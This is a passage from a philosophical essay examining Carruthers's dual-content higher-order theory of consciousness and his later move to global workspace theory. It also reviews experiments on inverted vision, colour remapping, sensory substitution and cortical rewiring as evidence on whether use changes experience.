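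Even then, it may be better to say that the percept *shows* the woman what her experience is like, much as a patch on the paint chart shows its own colour. A faded patch can misrepresent the paint in the tin, but it can't misrepresent its own colour, and we wouldn't ordinarily say that it represents that colour. Carruthers can't easily accept that percepts show experiences rather than represent them, because he wants to explain consciousness by what percepts represent.

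### Why two contents and not three

If a percept can gain a second content so easily, it is hard to see why it should have only two. On Carruthers's account, the woman applies purely recognitional concepts such as "this experience" by means of her percept's seeming content, so this content is itself available to a system that applies concepts to it. The reasoning that produced the second content might then give the percept a third, *seems to seem red*, then a fourth, and so on without end.

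Carruthers replies that what a concept is about depends on what a person can do with it, not on the content that prompts her to apply it. An experience of red prompts the woman to apply *red*, but *red* is a concept of a colour, not of an experience. Similarly, her percept's seeming content prompts her to apply "this experience", but what she recognises is the experience of red. For her percept to have a third content, she would need a recognitional concept of a seeming of a seeming, and he thinks nobody has one. He adds that further contents would not harm his theory.

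A philosophy student can learn to say "it seems to me that it seems red". On Carruthers's generous standard, a few concepts like this might be enough to give all her percepts a third content. He would answer that she constructed the concept by reasoning and can't apply it directly to anything.

He could also point out that the student doesn't need the further concept. *Red* and *seems red* differ, because a white wall can seem red. But whenever it seems to her that something seems red, it does seem red to her, so a further concept would add nothing. This is a principled reason to stop at two contents. It also applies to pain, whose content about the body can be false, though people rarely consider this possibility. For example, someone who feels pain in a missing foot is right about the feeling even though the foot isn't there.

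### Self-representation and mental quotation

Other philosophers have tried to make awareness of an experience part of the experience itself. On Kriegel's theory, a conscious state has one component that represents the tomato and another that represents the first component. Because both belong to the same state, the woman can't be aware of an experience that doesn't exist. But the second component could still misrepresent the first, for example by representing an experience of red as an experience of orange. Carruthers avoids this by using one vehicle for both contents, but this raises the question of whether seeming content could ever be false.

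Robert Van Gulick also appeals to consumer semantics. As Picciuto describes his view, a percept becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available as part of a larger, global state. The higher-order content is implicit in the way this state's links to other systems are adapted to what it represents. Fairly simple processes, including those that underlie some basic learning, can have such implicit content. Van Gulick therefore doesn't need the animal to have concepts of experience, and could avoid Pérez's objection. But such higher-order content is very thin, and it is less clear why it should amount to an experience of anything.

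Picciuto counts Carruthers among the self-representational theorists and argues that no existing theory in this group deals adequately with misrepresentation. He proposes that a conscious state works like quotation. Someone who writes "red" in quotation marks refers to the word by putting the word itself on the page. She can do this even with a word she doesn't understand, and she can't misdescribe the word because she isn't describing it. In Picciuto's theory, the higher-order part of a conscious state quotes the percept in a similar way. According to his dissertation, *Consciousness and Mental Quotation*, the percept becomes a component of the higher-order state, and the conscious state is the whole made up of both.

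Quotation handles the 988 shades easily, because the same quotation marks fit any word. A mental version could take in the percept of 413 with all its detail, whether or not the woman had a concept of the shade. Coleman (2015), in *Quotational higher-order thought theory*, develops a similar idea. He objects that on the main higher-order theories, the higher-order representation produces the qualities a person is aware of, and so cuts her off from her actual sensory states. He proposes that the mind embeds sensory qualities in a thought instead of representing them. This fits the suggestion that a percept shows its owner an experience, because showing doesn't require the possibility of error.

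However, a quotational theory needs a higher-order state to do the quoting. When the woman looks around her kitchen, that state would have to quote everything she consciously sees, whereas Carruthers needs only a mindreading system that is ready to use any part of it. The theory also has to explain why an unconscious percept would start to feel like something once a thought quoted it, since putting a word in quotation marks doesn't change the word.

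## Can later use change what a percept is like?

Quotation marks leave a word as it was. Making a percept available to a mindreading system seems to leave the percept as it was too, which suggests a short argument against dual-content theory:

1. What a percept is like at a given moment depends only on how that percept is at that moment.
2. If a mindreading system becomes able to use the percept but does nothing with it, the percept stays exactly as it was.
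3. So a mindreading system that does nothing can't change what the percept is like.

Carruthers answers that the mere possibility of a thought gives the percept an actual second content. This answer helps only if a change in a percept's content can be a change in what the percept is like.

The mindreading system comes later than vision in the stream of processing, but its readiness to use a percept exists at the same time as the percept. Carruthers claims that what another part of the woman's brain is ready to do at noon helps determine what her percept is like at noon. He doesn't claim that a thought she has at five past twelve could change how the tomato looked to her at noon.

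### Vehicle, content and character

When a percept gains a consumer, its vehicle, its content or its character might change. The vehicle needn't change, since the activity in the woman's visual system can be the same whatever later processes do with it. A thing can gain or lose some properties without changing in itself. A banknote, for example, stops being money when the government withdraws it, although the paper is the same. According to consumer semantics, a percept's content can change in this way, because it depends partly on how the percept is used. The dispute is about whether its character can too.

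The table gives four views of what happens when a percept becomes available to a mindreading system that does nothing with it.

| | Does the content change? | Does the character change? | Which premise is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carruthers in 2000 | Yes, it gains *seems red* | Yes | That the percept stays as it was |
| Tye | No | No | That character depends only on the percept |
| Rosenthal | No | Not until an actual thought occurs | That character depends only on the percept |
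| Papineau | Possibly | No | Neither |

Tye agrees that an idle mindreading system makes no difference, but he can't accept that character depends only on the percept. On his theory, as Pérez sets it out, a conscious percept's content must be "poised" for use by the systems that form beliefs and make decisions. Whether it is poised depends partly on those systems, so a percept could stop being conscious if they broke down while vision still worked. Rosenthal also makes consciousness depend on something outside the percept, a thought about it. Papineau holds that states with the same conscious properties could have represented different things, so he can accept the whole argument.

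Most of Carruthers's opponents therefore can't use the argument as it stands. A follower of Tye would have to explain why the readiness of a belief-forming system can matter to what a percept is like when the readiness of a mindreading system can't.

Carruthers insists that the second content is actual. But a banknote's value is also actual, even though it isn't a property of the paper itself. A critic can therefore restate the argument in terms of the vehicle: character depends only on the vehicle, the vehicle hasn't changed, so the character hasn't changed either.

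Carruthers has to deny that character depends only on the vehicle, and he has a reasonable case. Suppose someone kept a piece of visual cortex alive in a dish, with the same pattern of activity as the woman's percept of the tomato. It is far from obvious that the tissue would experience red. If the rest of the brain matters, then attaching a mindreading system changes something that character depends on. This fits his commitment to narrow content, which implies that people with identical brains have identical experiences, but not that identical patterns in two different brains feel the same.

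Even so, it is easier to believe that activity in the rest of the brain affects what a percept is like than that the brain's unused abilities do. The clearest test of Carruthers's view is a case in which only an unused ability changes.

### One minute without mindreading

Suppose the woman is slicing the tomato at noon when a device blocks the link between store C and her mindreading system for one minute. Her visual system works as before. Her percepts still enter C and reach the systems that form beliefs, make plans and store memories, and she could still tell her guest what colour the tomato was if he asked. She is thinking about dinner, and during that minute she wouldn't have thought about her experiences anyway, so she loses only an ability that she wasn't going to use.

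If a percept has its seeming content because it is available to the mindreading system, her percepts lose that content at noon and regain it a minute later. Dual-content theory implies that there is nothing it is like for her to see the tomato during that minute. She goes on slicing without cutting herself, and nobody watching could tell that anything had changed.

She couldn't tell either. If someone asks her afterwards whether the tomato stopped looking red for a while, she will sincerely say no, and so report an experience that, on Carruthers's theory, she never had. She remembers the tomato as red throughout, and her memory image has a seeming content on his account because it is now available to her mindreading system.

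Many people will think this refutes the theory, because losing all visual experience for a minute is a very large change, and it seems incredible that blocking an unused link could cause it. Carruthers can reply that his theory predicts that the woman wouldn't notice, because noticing that she had no experience would itself be a thought about experience. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on her testimony. But it works equally well for any theory on which people can lose visual experience without noticing, so it gives no reason to believe that she lost it.

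Rosenthal's theory may have a similar result, but he would say that until noon the woman was having thoughts about her visual states, most of them unconscious. If the device stopped those thoughts, her experience would end when something that was happening in her brain ended. On Carruthers's theory, her experience ends when such thoughts are no longer possible, even if she wasn't having any.

He might try to avoid the result by saying that the device hides the percept's disposition without removing it. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although the foam would stop it from breaking. In the same way, the percept might still be disposed to lead to the judgement "it seems red" even though the device blocks that judgement. Carruthers uses a similar idea in a thought experiment about people who see heat.

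### Seeing heat as white

In this thought experiment, which Carruthers adapts from Paul Churchland, a machine in a man's corneas turns radiant heat into shades of grey. Hotter things look whiter to him. A just-boiled kettle looks white, and a tomato from the fridge looks almost black.

Carruthers treats this as a possible objection to his own view. Once the man learns what the machine does, he starts to form beliefs about heat when he sees something white. If use fixes content, it seems his percepts should come to represent heat. But hot things would presumably still look white to him, in which case what his percepts represent would no longer explain what they are like.

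Carruthers sees no difficulty if the man keeps his colour concepts. He still recognises white directly and then infers that the thing is hot. Only the direct recognition is crucial to fixing content, so the man's percepts still represent white and feel as they did before.

The case is harder if the man loses his colour concepts, perhaps through amnesia, so that *hot* and *warm* become the concepts he applies directly to what he sees. Carruthers no longer has the intuition that the man's experience would be the same. It would be the same in some respects, because the input side of his visual system works as before, and a very hot object might still dazzle him. But suppose someone removes the machine without the man's knowledge, and he then meets a person dressed all in white. Carruthers thinks this person would seem incandescent to him, as though glowing from within.

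Carruthers gives the same answer about someone who has worn the machine since birth and so never had colour concepts based on sight. But he adds that the percepts the man with amnesia has of hot things still have the content *white* if he would have judged "seems white" had he kept his concepts. The percepts of the man who never had colour concepts also have that content if the same state would lead a normally sighted person to judge "seems white". Carruthers doesn't try to establish whether either condition holds, because he says this would probably take a full theory of content, and he needs only some aspects of perceptual content to depend on consumers.

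His answer about the man with amnesia therefore leaves open whether the man's experience changes considerably or the narrow content of his percepts, which on Carruthers's theory determines what they are like, stays the same. The example of the glowing person doesn't settle the matter. A critic can say that the white clothes look to this man just as they look to everyone else, and that he wrongly takes the look as a sign of great heat. In any case, there is something it is like for him to see at every stage of the story, so the example could show at most that a change in first-order consumers can alter the character of an experience. A mindreading system has to do something more surprising, which is to make a percept feel like something when it felt like nothing before.

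Carruthers's qualification offers a way to deal with the disconnected minute. The woman's percept would lead her to judge "it seems red" if the device were off, so perhaps it keeps its seeming content while the device is on. But too many percepts pass this test. A two-year-old's percept of a tomato might well lead to the same judgement in someone with an adult's mindreading system. The percept that guides D.F.'s hand to the slot might lead to a judgement about how the slot looks if it could reach her mindreading system. Yet on Carruthers's theory, there is nothing it is like to have either percept.

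He could restrict the test to cases where everything the judgement requires is in place but something blocks it. The two-year-old lacks the concept, and in D.F. the percept that guides her hand has no link to the mindreading system. The woman in the kitchen has both. The restriction is sensible but hard to apply over time. If the device stays on for thirty years and the nerve fibres slowly wither, she will eventually have no link. At some point she would stop having visual experiences, although nothing in her vision had changed and the link did not go from blocked to missing at any particular moment.

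Teleosemantics can explain the minute more easily, because a percept could still have the function of informing the mindreading system while something prevents it from doing so. But a defender who takes this route must also deal with Swampman and the first person to grasp the is–seems distinction. Inferential-role semantics avoids those problems only by relying on what a person can do now, which the device changes.

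### Conscious states that the subject can't reach

On dual-content theory, the woman has no visual experience during the disconnected minute, although she can do almost everything with her percepts. The theory also allows for experience that the person can't access. If a second mindreading system monitored the percepts that guide the hand, they would have dual content, and Carruthers accepts that they would be phenomenally conscious. He accepts the same result in two related cases.

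One example is the unconscious mind as Freud described it, which would need access to what the person sees and hears to produce a revealing slip of the tongue at the right moment. It would probably also need the is–seems distinction, for instance to work out how a dream will seem to the conscious mind. Its percepts would then have dual content. Most people would say that nothing in an unconscious mind could be phenomenally conscious. Carruthers thinks Freud's theory is almost completely false, but says that if it were true, each person would contain two centres of subjectivity, neither of which could access the other's experiences.

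The other case is inside the visual system. When the woman turns her head, the image of the tomato moves across her retinas, and her visual system has to distinguish this from movement of the tomato itself. It might use information about what she intends to do. If this involved thoughts about her intentions, there would be higher-order thoughts within vision, and they might give dual content to states she could never report.

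Carruthers gives three reasons why the visual system is unlikely to use higher-order thought. Higher-order thought seems to have evolved only once, for social purposes. The visual system would need only a simple signal that the muscles are about to move. And thoughts about intentions wouldn't produce seeming content, because that requires a concept of experience as something subjective that can mislead. But if a visual system did apply concepts of experience to its own states, he says, those states would be phenomenally conscious even though the person had no access to them.

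He could avoid all these results by requiring that a conscious state also be available for planning and report. He declines because he thinks seeming content already explains why a state feels like something, so the requirement would only exclude unwelcome examples. This is consistent with his earlier criticism of first-order theorists for a similar move.

It does raise the question of who the feeling is for. A Freudian unconscious might count as a subject, since it would have goals and beliefs of its own, but a part of the visual system would not. Carruthers says that its states could be phenomenally conscious without being experiences, but it's hard to understand what this would mean. Phenomenal consciousness is a matter of what it is like *for someone* to be in a state, and the only subject here seems to be the woman, who is unaware of it.

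These concessions also weaken Carruthers's case against Tye. He objects to conscious states that people can't become aware of, but his own theory permits them. He can still say he expects none in actual people, whereas Tye may have to accept some in anyone whose movements depend on unconscious vision. That makes Carruthers's theory less strange in practice, but the two theories no longer differ in principle on this point.

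### Would a second content explain the feel?

Carruthers sets a demanding standard for explaining consciousness when he criticises Rosenthal, who argues from the experience of people learning about wine. All wine tastes much the same to a beginner, but the tastes become richer and more distinct as she acquires new concepts. Rosenthal suggests that phenomenal properties may in general come from thoughts about experience.

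Carruthers replies that the wine taster has learned concepts such as *smooth* and *fruity*, which she applies to the wine and not to her experience of it. He adds that even if Rosenthal were right about the example, it would show when a percept becomes phenomenally conscious without explaining what phenomenal consciousness is.

By this standard, dual-content theory must claim more than that feeling accompanies a second content. Carruthers does, because he says the feel of an experience consists in its seeming content. He asks the reader to look at a tomato and consider whether the contents *red* and *seems red* are all there is to the experience. He admits that the natural answer is no, and attributes this to purely recognitional concepts, which would make any reduction seem to leave something out. He may be right, but a first-order theorist can defend a reduction to world content in the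 same way.

According to Pérez, Carruthers held in his 2005 book that the brute identities of first-order theories aren't enough for a genuine reductive explanation. An identity is brute if nothing explains why it holds. First-order theorists say that phenomenal consciousness just is fine-grained content that is poised for use in thought. The objection is that this doesn't explain why such content should feel like anything.

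Carruthers also listed six things that a successful theory should explain. Two are why conscious states have a subjective aspect and why there seems to be a gap between the physical facts and the facts about consciousness. The other four are why people believe that the properties of their experience are intrinsic, and why they think of experience as ineffable, private and infallibly known.

Pérez replies that everything on this list except the subjective aspect concerns how people think about their experience. In her view, Carruthers has changed the subject. If asked why people regard their experiences as private or ineffable, a first-order theorist would probably mention the mindreading system and its special concepts, but his answer would be about people's thoughts about their experiences. A theory of experience should explain what Descartes was undergoing as he sat in his chair, whether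 he was seeing the world or an evil genius was deceiving him.

Pérez also doubts that appearances matter as much to ordinary experience as Carruthers's theory implies. The woman in the kitchen is usually conscious of a red tomato, not of something that appears to be a red tomato. She rarely considers that it might be a mere appearance, and Pérez thinks a theory of experience should start from the ordinary case. Carruthers has a good answer, because he requires only that the woman be able to think about appearances, even if she isn't doing so at the time.

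He could also defend his interest in how people think about experience. The belief that experiences are intrinsic and private is a large part of why people conclude that no physical theory could account for them, so explaining that belief removes a reason to believe in qualia. The explanation is therefore relevant, but it supports a claim about people's concepts and doesn't show that their percepts have a second content.

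That leaves the subjective aspect. Pérez says that someone attending to a tomato finds only one kind of quality, and can distinguish the tomato's qualities from those of her experience only when she thinks about the experience. If so, nothing on the list requires a seeming content.

Pérez's diagnosis is convincing about most of the list, but it doesn't remove the charge against first-order theories, because she hasn't explained why poised content should feel like anything. However, Carruthers faces much the same question. If someone writes "it seems red to me" on a slip of paper, the slip represents a seeming but has no experience. Carruthers can reply that the writing isn't analog and isn't in anything like store C. But a two-year-old's percept has both features, and on his theory there is nothing it is like to have it. So the feel has to come from combining these features with content about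 how things seem. To explain why this combination should feel like anything, Carruthers can say only that this is what feeling consists in.

He might be satisfied with that. He imagines a world in which all jade is jadeite, because nephrite, the other mineral we call jade, never formed there. Scientists in that world could explain jade's properties by discovering what jadeite is made of, even though a different mineral could have had the same properties. Likewise, he says, phenomenal consciousness may consist in dual content in our world, even if it could have consisted in something else. This is a reasonable limit on what a theory has to show. But jadeite's composition explains jade's properties in that world, and the critics complain that dual content doesn't explain the feel of seeing red in a comparable way.

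### Why Carruthers gave the theory up

In 2017 Carruthers withdrew his two main arguments against first-order theories. Closer to Truth's *Carruthers's First-Order Representationalism* quotes his *In Defence of First-Order Representationalism*: "Neither argument now seems to me to have been successful."

One argument was that people can have purely recognitional concepts of experience only if their percepts have a higher-order analog content to base them on. His objections to Loar and Dretske depended on this. The other was that first-order theories can accommodate the difference between conscious and unconscious perception but can't really explain it. He had supported this second argument with the cases of D.F. and blindsight.

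He also gave a positive reason for preferring first-order theories. There is extensive evidence that conscious experience occurs together with global broadcasting, in which the brain makes a percept available to many systems at once, and he thinks first-order theories accommodate this evidence most easily.

Carruthers describes some of the evidence in *2. The Global Workspace*, a January 2020 blog post. In some experiments, experimenters show people a stimulus so brief and faint that they are aware of it on only about half of the trials. The stimulus is the same each time, but brain activity is widespread when they are aware of it and local when they aren't. The difference also appears when people don't have to respond. He grants that, strictly speaking, such results show only what accompanies phenomenal consciousness. But he thinks that anyone with good reasons to reject non-physical qualia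 may conclude that consciousness is the broadcasting of fine-grained content.

These experiments don't count against dual-content theory on their own. In a normal adult, the mindreading system is one of the systems that receive a broadcast percept, so both theories imply that broadcast percepts are conscious. Carruthers chose between them on grounds of simplicity in his 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds*. According to Simon, in his review of *Human and Animal Minds*, the book sets four conditions for a theory of phenomenal consciousness:

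- People can consciously distinguish more than they have concepts for.
- Unconscious perception is widespread, even in the ventral stream.
- People can think about their conscious states in ways that make zombies seem possible.
- A human mental state is either conscious or not, with nothing in between.

Carruthers holds that dual-content theory meets all four conditions, but that global workspace theory does too and is simpler. Simon says that Carruthers used to think global workspace theory failed one of them. Given what Carruthers withdrew in 2017, this was probably the one about zombies.

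To show that the simpler theory meets it, Carruthers needed a new account of how people think "this experience". On the account Simon describes, the woman's attention keeps her percept of the tomato in working memory. Her mindreading system supplies the general concept of a perceptual state, which she uses to think something like "this perceptual state". That concept makes her thought about an experience, so her percept doesn't have to be about anything except the tomato.

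Carruthers had earlier insisted that a person can coherently suppose that *this* might not have been an experience. The new account could still allow this, even though it makes the idea of a perceptual state part of the concept. That idea could help her pick out *this* without committing her to its being a perceptual state, just as someone can use the word "star" to pick out something in the sky while wondering whether it is really a planet.

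Carruthers now comes close to what Pérez said against him. In *3. Reducing the Phenomenal*, another of the 2020 posts, he writes that the puzzle of consciousness arises "at the level of thought", not at the level of what those thoughts are about. In a comment on *1. Consciousness Problems*, he adds that self-consciousness is necessary for phenomenal consciousness to become a problem. On this view, a mindreading system explains why the woman can be puzzled by her experience of the tomato, but it doesn't make her percept feel like something.

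Much of the 2000 theory survives. Carruthers still thinks that conscious percepts are those whose fine-grained content is available to many consumers, and that no inner scanner is needed. He still uses special concepts of experience to explain why zombies are conceivable. He also still thinks that use plays an important role in fixing what some mental items refer to. Simon quotes him as saying that people's "classificatory dispositions" fix what their concepts of experience apply to, and objects that other factors might help fix this, such as which natural kinds are nearby.

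Carruthers no longer claims that a percept needs a seeming content in order to be conscious. He gave up the claim because he thinks a simpler theory explains as much as dual-content theory, not because he had decided that an idle consumer can't change a percept's content. A defender of seeming content could accept this and still say that percepts have such a content, since on the 2000 account they acquire it automatically, but it wouldn't be what makes them conscious.

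The change also gives Carruthers a better response to the argument about idle consumers. Broadcasting is something that actually happens to a percept, and in *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020) he says it has a sharp threshold, so that activity either spreads throughout the brain or doesn't. So he no longer has to claim that a mere readiness to have thoughts about experience can make an unconscious percept conscious.

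The new theory has difficulties too, because it doesn't specify exactly which consumers a broadcast has to reach. Carruthers concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are phenomenally conscious and, according to Simon, accepts the same conclusion about infants. In 2000 he would have said that a baby's pain feels like nothing to her, but he now thinks there is no definite answer to whether it feels like anything.

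He also suggests that the question of whether a creature is phenomenally conscious can be understood as asking whether it would judge some of its states to be *this experience* if it had the dispositions that underlie a person's use of that concept. Giving a goldfish these dispositions would mean adding a great deal to its mind, and a given state of the fish might end up inside the workspace or outside it, depending on how this was done. The woman with the blocked link would only need the device switched off, and she would then judge that she was having the same experience of the tomato as before. So Carruthers's present view suggests that she is conscious of the tomato throughout the minute.

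## Do experiments show that use changes how things look?

Nobody can briefly cut the link between a person's percepts and her mindreading system and ask her what she missed. But Carruthers thought in 2000 that experiments already supported a more general principle, that a change in consumers can change what a percept is like. His main example was inverting spectacles. People who put them on see everything upside down and move clumsily. In time, he says, "the visual field rights itself", as long as they can move around and act. The light reaching their eyes has not changed, so he concludes that the change comes from the systems that plan and control action, which have learned to interpret the percepts the other way round. An adapted wearer also sees things upright while she sits quietly and thinks about something else, because she is still disposed to reach and walk in the right directions.

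This example supports him only if vision turns upright and a change in the consumers is the cause. If the visual system itself began to produce a different percept, the vehicle would have changed, and even someone who thinks character depends only on the vehicle would expect things to look different.

### Stratton's lenses

The claim that vision turns upright goes back to George Stratton, a psychologist at the University of California who published his results in 1897. His lenses swapped left and right as well as up and down, and let him see with only one eye. *The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017), a history of this research, reports that he used the lenses for a total of 87 hours and wore eye patches at night.

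In *Vision Without Inversion of the Retinal Image*, Stratton writes that by the seventh day he could pace around his room without feeling any conflict, as long as his legs stayed in or near his field of view. But some of his old reactions remained. When he moved a hot iron to the edge of his visual field, near where his left hand would have been under the old arrangement, he felt the unseen hand shrink from it, although the iron was several feet away.

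On the eighth day, everything looked right side up whenever he had a vivid sense of his body in its new position. When the old sense of his body came back, he seemed to be looking at the scene from an inverted body.

This is less than Carruthers needs, because Stratton's visual field could have become upright, as he used the word, while looking the same as on the first day. Stratton thought that a whole visual field is neither upright nor inverted in itself, and that "upright vision" just means harmony between sight and touch. He explained his adaptation by new associations between the two senses.

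Stratton's experience after removing the lenses also counts against a complete reversal. If his visual experience had flipped to compensate for the lenses, the world should have looked upside down without them. Sachse and colleagues say that it did look topsy-turvy to him. Stratton himself reported that the scene was bewildering for several hours, but wrote, "It was hardly the feeling, though, that things were upside down."

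### The Innsbruck goggles

Clearer reports of upright vision come from Innsbruck, where Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler ran experiments with goggles from the 1930s onwards. Sachse and colleagues describe a typical course. For the first three days the world looked upside down, and a wearer might hold his cup the wrong way up when someone was about to fill it. By the fifth day, things looked upright when he traced their shapes with his hands. From the sixth day they stayed upright, and when he took the goggles off, the world looked upside down for a few minutes.

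These reports would support Carruthers's view, but other descriptions of the Innsbruck work are less clear. Between 1947 and 1954, five people there spent five days to two weeks wearing mirrors that turned their view upside down. From about the third day, they said that what they saw was increasingly ambiguous. An object might look upside down at one moment and upright at another, depending on the context and on how strongly it seemed to defy gravity. Perhaps they were using what they knew about the world to interpret an image that was still inverted.

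Klein (2007) argues in *Kicking the Kohler habit* that Kohler's experiments don't show that vision turned upright at the same time as skill returned. Sachse and colleagues also say that movement recovered before perception. Carruthers could explain a delay, since a wearer might learn to reach correctly before she is ready to judge directly which way up things are. But a delay would mean that dispositions to act can change a good deal without any change in experience.

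### A test of upright vision

In 1999, David Linden and colleagues in Frankfurt published a test that didn't depend only on what wearers said. Four men aged 20 to 28, three of whom had co-written the paper, wore inverting devices for up to ten days. One wore prisms that rotated the image 180 degrees, as Stratton's lenses had. The other three wore an Innsbruck-type mirror.

By the third day, all four could walk without a stick. Later they rode bicycles and found their way through a crowded department store. Fine movements remained slow, and on the last day copying an object with building bricks still took them about twice as long as before the experiment. None of them ever said he had regained upright vision. At times they felt, much as Stratton had, that they were upside down and the world wasn't.

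The researchers also showed the four men wearing inverting goggles shaded circles that look like bumps or hollows depending on whether the light seems to come from above or below. Inverting such a picture makes the bumps look like hollows. If a man's vision had turned upright, we might expect him to see the bumps as bumps again. Three of the men gave the inverted answers until they took the goggles off. From the fifth day, the fourth man gave the normal answer about 75 per cent of the time, but like the others, he never reported upright vision. All four were also slower to read normally printed phrases than phrases inverted to cancel out the effect of the goggles.

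Brain scans showed that the early visual areas still mapped the visual field as before. In the three men whose maps the researchers compared, about 65 to 86 per cent of the measured points kept their place. A true reversal would have brought this figure close to zero, and the researchers attributed the remaining differences to variation between scans.

This experiment altered the input once, gave the consumers time to adapt, and measured behaviour, reports and neural responses. It is therefore very close to the case Carruthers describes. The result goes against him, because things still looked upside down to the men even after they began using their vision in a new way.

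Only four men took part, and three of them knew what the experiment was for. The shading test may also depend on early visual processes that would stay the same even if a man's sense of up and down had changed. But a Japanese experiment from 1980 had a similar result with two medical students who weren't among the researchers. They wore inverting prisms for seven days, apart from breaks for sleep, meals, baths and some of the tests. On the last day, both rode a bicycle along a 50-metre course but said that the world was still upside down. One of them had suggested the day before that "seeing correctly" might mean moving skilfully without being aware that things are upside down. If earlier wearers used the words this way, that would explain much of the disagreement.

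Degenaar (2014), in *Through the inverting glass*, thinks the dispute rests on a misleading picture of vision. He wore glasses that swapped left and right, and he argues that asking whether a "visual image" stays inverted or turns back calls for a finer analysis of how sight and movement are connected. If he is right, some aspects of a wearer's spatial experience may change while others don't. Carruthers could then cite the aspects that change as some support for his view, but he couldn't rely on the claim that the whole visual field turns upright.

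Carruthers could also accept Linden's result. He says that the man who sees heat as white still has percepts of white if he only infers that things are hot. Similarly, an adapted wearer might directly recognise that the lamp looks upside down and rely on a learned rule to reach for it. Her percept would then keep its old content, and consumer semantics would imply that the lamp still looks upside down. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory compatible with either result, so inverting spectacles no longer provide evidence for it.

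### Blue tomatoes

A more recent experiment used colour, so it is closer to the example of the tomato percept. Grush, Jaswal and colleagues describe it in *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum*. They connected goggles to a camera and a laptop that shifted every colour by 120 degrees around the colour circle, so red things looked blue, blue things looked green and green things looked red. One of the researchers wore the goggles for several hours a day for a week. Another wore them continuously for six days, slept in a blindfold and showered in the dark with his eyes closed.

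At first, colours were unstable. When the first researcher switched on his office light, everything changed hue, and a wooden block seemed to change colour as he turned it in his hand. After a few days, colours were stable again for both men, but tomatoes never went back to looking red while they wore the goggles. When the second man took the goggles off, normal colours were unstable for him for a few hours.

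Grush and colleagues altered the visual input and relied mainly on reports, with some behavioural tests. Colours came to look stable again, which shows that experience adapted in one respect. But the visual system could have made this change itself by adjusting to how the new colours varied with the light, so the result doesn't show that consumers changed the percepts.

The fact that the tomatoes still looked blue doesn't refute Carruthers either, because it isn't clear how much the consumers changed. The researchers tested whether the men had begun to connect the word "red" immediately with things that looked blue to them. They used a Stroop task, in which the meaning of a word can interfere with naming the colour of its letters, but got no reliable result. If the men still had to work out that a blue-looking tomato was red, Carruthers would expect it to go on looking blue. The researchers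 describe the work as something like a pilot study.

### Seeing with the skin

Sensory substitution seems to offer better evidence that use can change experience. In 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a device that turned the picture from a television camera into vibrations on a blind person's back. The vibrations came from a 20-by-20 grid of points built into a dentist's chair. With practice, users learned to recognise simple shapes and then ordinary objects.

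People who pointed the camera themselves came to report objects in front of them, whereas those who sat still while it stayed fixed or someone else moved it generally felt patterns on their skin. Once, when an experimenter changed the zoom without warning, the user raised his arms and leaned back as though something were rushing towards him from the front, even though the vibration was on his back and he hadn't moved the camera.

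This incident fits Carruthers's view that a trained person's dispositions matter even when she isn't acting. The comparison between active and passive users supports him less, because moving the camera changes the input as well as its use. Someone who turns the camera to the left feels the pattern shift in a regular way, and can learn from this that the pattern depends on something in front of her. The device therefore changed the input and its consumers together, and researchers measured what users recognized and reported.

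The reports are also open to interpretation. Ned Block argued in 2003 that a user's experience may still be tactile even though she learns about distant objects through it. A blind person who taps a kerb with a cane learns about the kerb from sensations in her hand, and may attend to the kerb rather than the sensations. If the vibrating chair works similarly, users gain a new ability to perceive where things are, but the character of their experience may change much less than the reports suggest.

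### Light in the auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur and colleagues rewired the brains of newborn ferrets. They removed some of the usual targets of the nerves from the eyes and cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound to the cortex. Nerves from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus. As the ferrets matured, cells in their auditory cortex responded to light, and many responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do.

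In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur reported a behavioral test of ferrets with only one hemisphere rewired. They trained the ferrets, using the normal hemisphere, to go to one spout for a reward after a light and to another after a sound. Then they showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway served. The ferrets mostly went to the light spout, so they treated these signals as visual although the auditory cortex was processing them.

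An input-side theorist can explain this easily, because light caused the activity. But a consumer theorist can also explain it, because the researchers altered the input at birth and the systems that use the auditory cortex's output had months to adjust. The experiment does show that an area of cortex has no fixed function that determines how an animal will use its activity. Since the researchers measured neural responses and choices, the experiment can't show what the lights were like for the ferrets, or whether they were like anything.

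### When experience follows the input

In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (2003), Susan Hurley and Alva Noë asked what determines a person's experience when a brain area receives a new kind of input. Sometimes the experience matches the new input, which they called deference. People who have been blind since early childhood, for example, use their visual cortex to read Braille. If researchers disrupt that area with a magnetic pulse, readers report missing or extra dots under their fingers, so the area seems to support touch. In other cases the experience still matches the area's earlier role, which they called dominance. After an amputation, a touch on the face can activate the part of the brain that used to serve the missing arm, and the person may feel the touch in that arm.

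Hurley and Noë suggested that the difference depends on movement. When a blind reader moves her finger, the pattern of dots she feels changes in a regular way, and this lets her brain make the visual cortex part of a skill of touch. The amputee can't explore the missing arm like this, so the old kind of experience persists. Their suggestion belongs to a wider theory that "perceiving is a way of acting" (Noë 2006, *Précis of Action in Perception*).

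One difficulty is coloured hearing, in which people see colours when they hear words or other sounds. They have a lifetime to explore how sounds depend on their movements, yet the colours remain. In *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, Prinz (2006) objects to seven lines of evidence that Noë offers. Klein adds that in Linden's experiment vision didn't turn upright when the theory predicts that it should.

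Hurley and Noë's account makes experience depend on a skill that links movement with sensation, which a monkey or a baby can have. If correct, the account may support the principle that use matters to experience, but it gives no reason to think, as Carruthers does, that a mindreading system is one of the consumers that matter.

### Testing the claim about mindreading

All the experiments on humans tested whether an experience that participants already had would change. Carruthers's claim about mindreading is stronger, because it concerns whether there is any experience at all. To test it directly, researchers would have to add or remove the mindreading system's ability to use percepts while keeping vision, belief and planning the same, and then find out whether there was anything it was like to see.

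Childhood provides a natural change of roughly this kind, since most children begin to pass the appearance–reality task between the ages of 3 and 5. Some research has connected what children see with what they understand about representation. In 2001, Alison Gopnik and Andrea Rosati showed children ambiguous pictures, such as the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit. Adults who know it can be either usually see it switch between the two. Three-year-olds seldom reported a switch, even after the experimenters had pointed out both animals, but five-year-olds were much more likely to. In 2005, Martin Doherty and Marina Wimmer found that children could acknowledge both interpretations at about the age when they pass false-belief tests, but generally began to experience the switches later.

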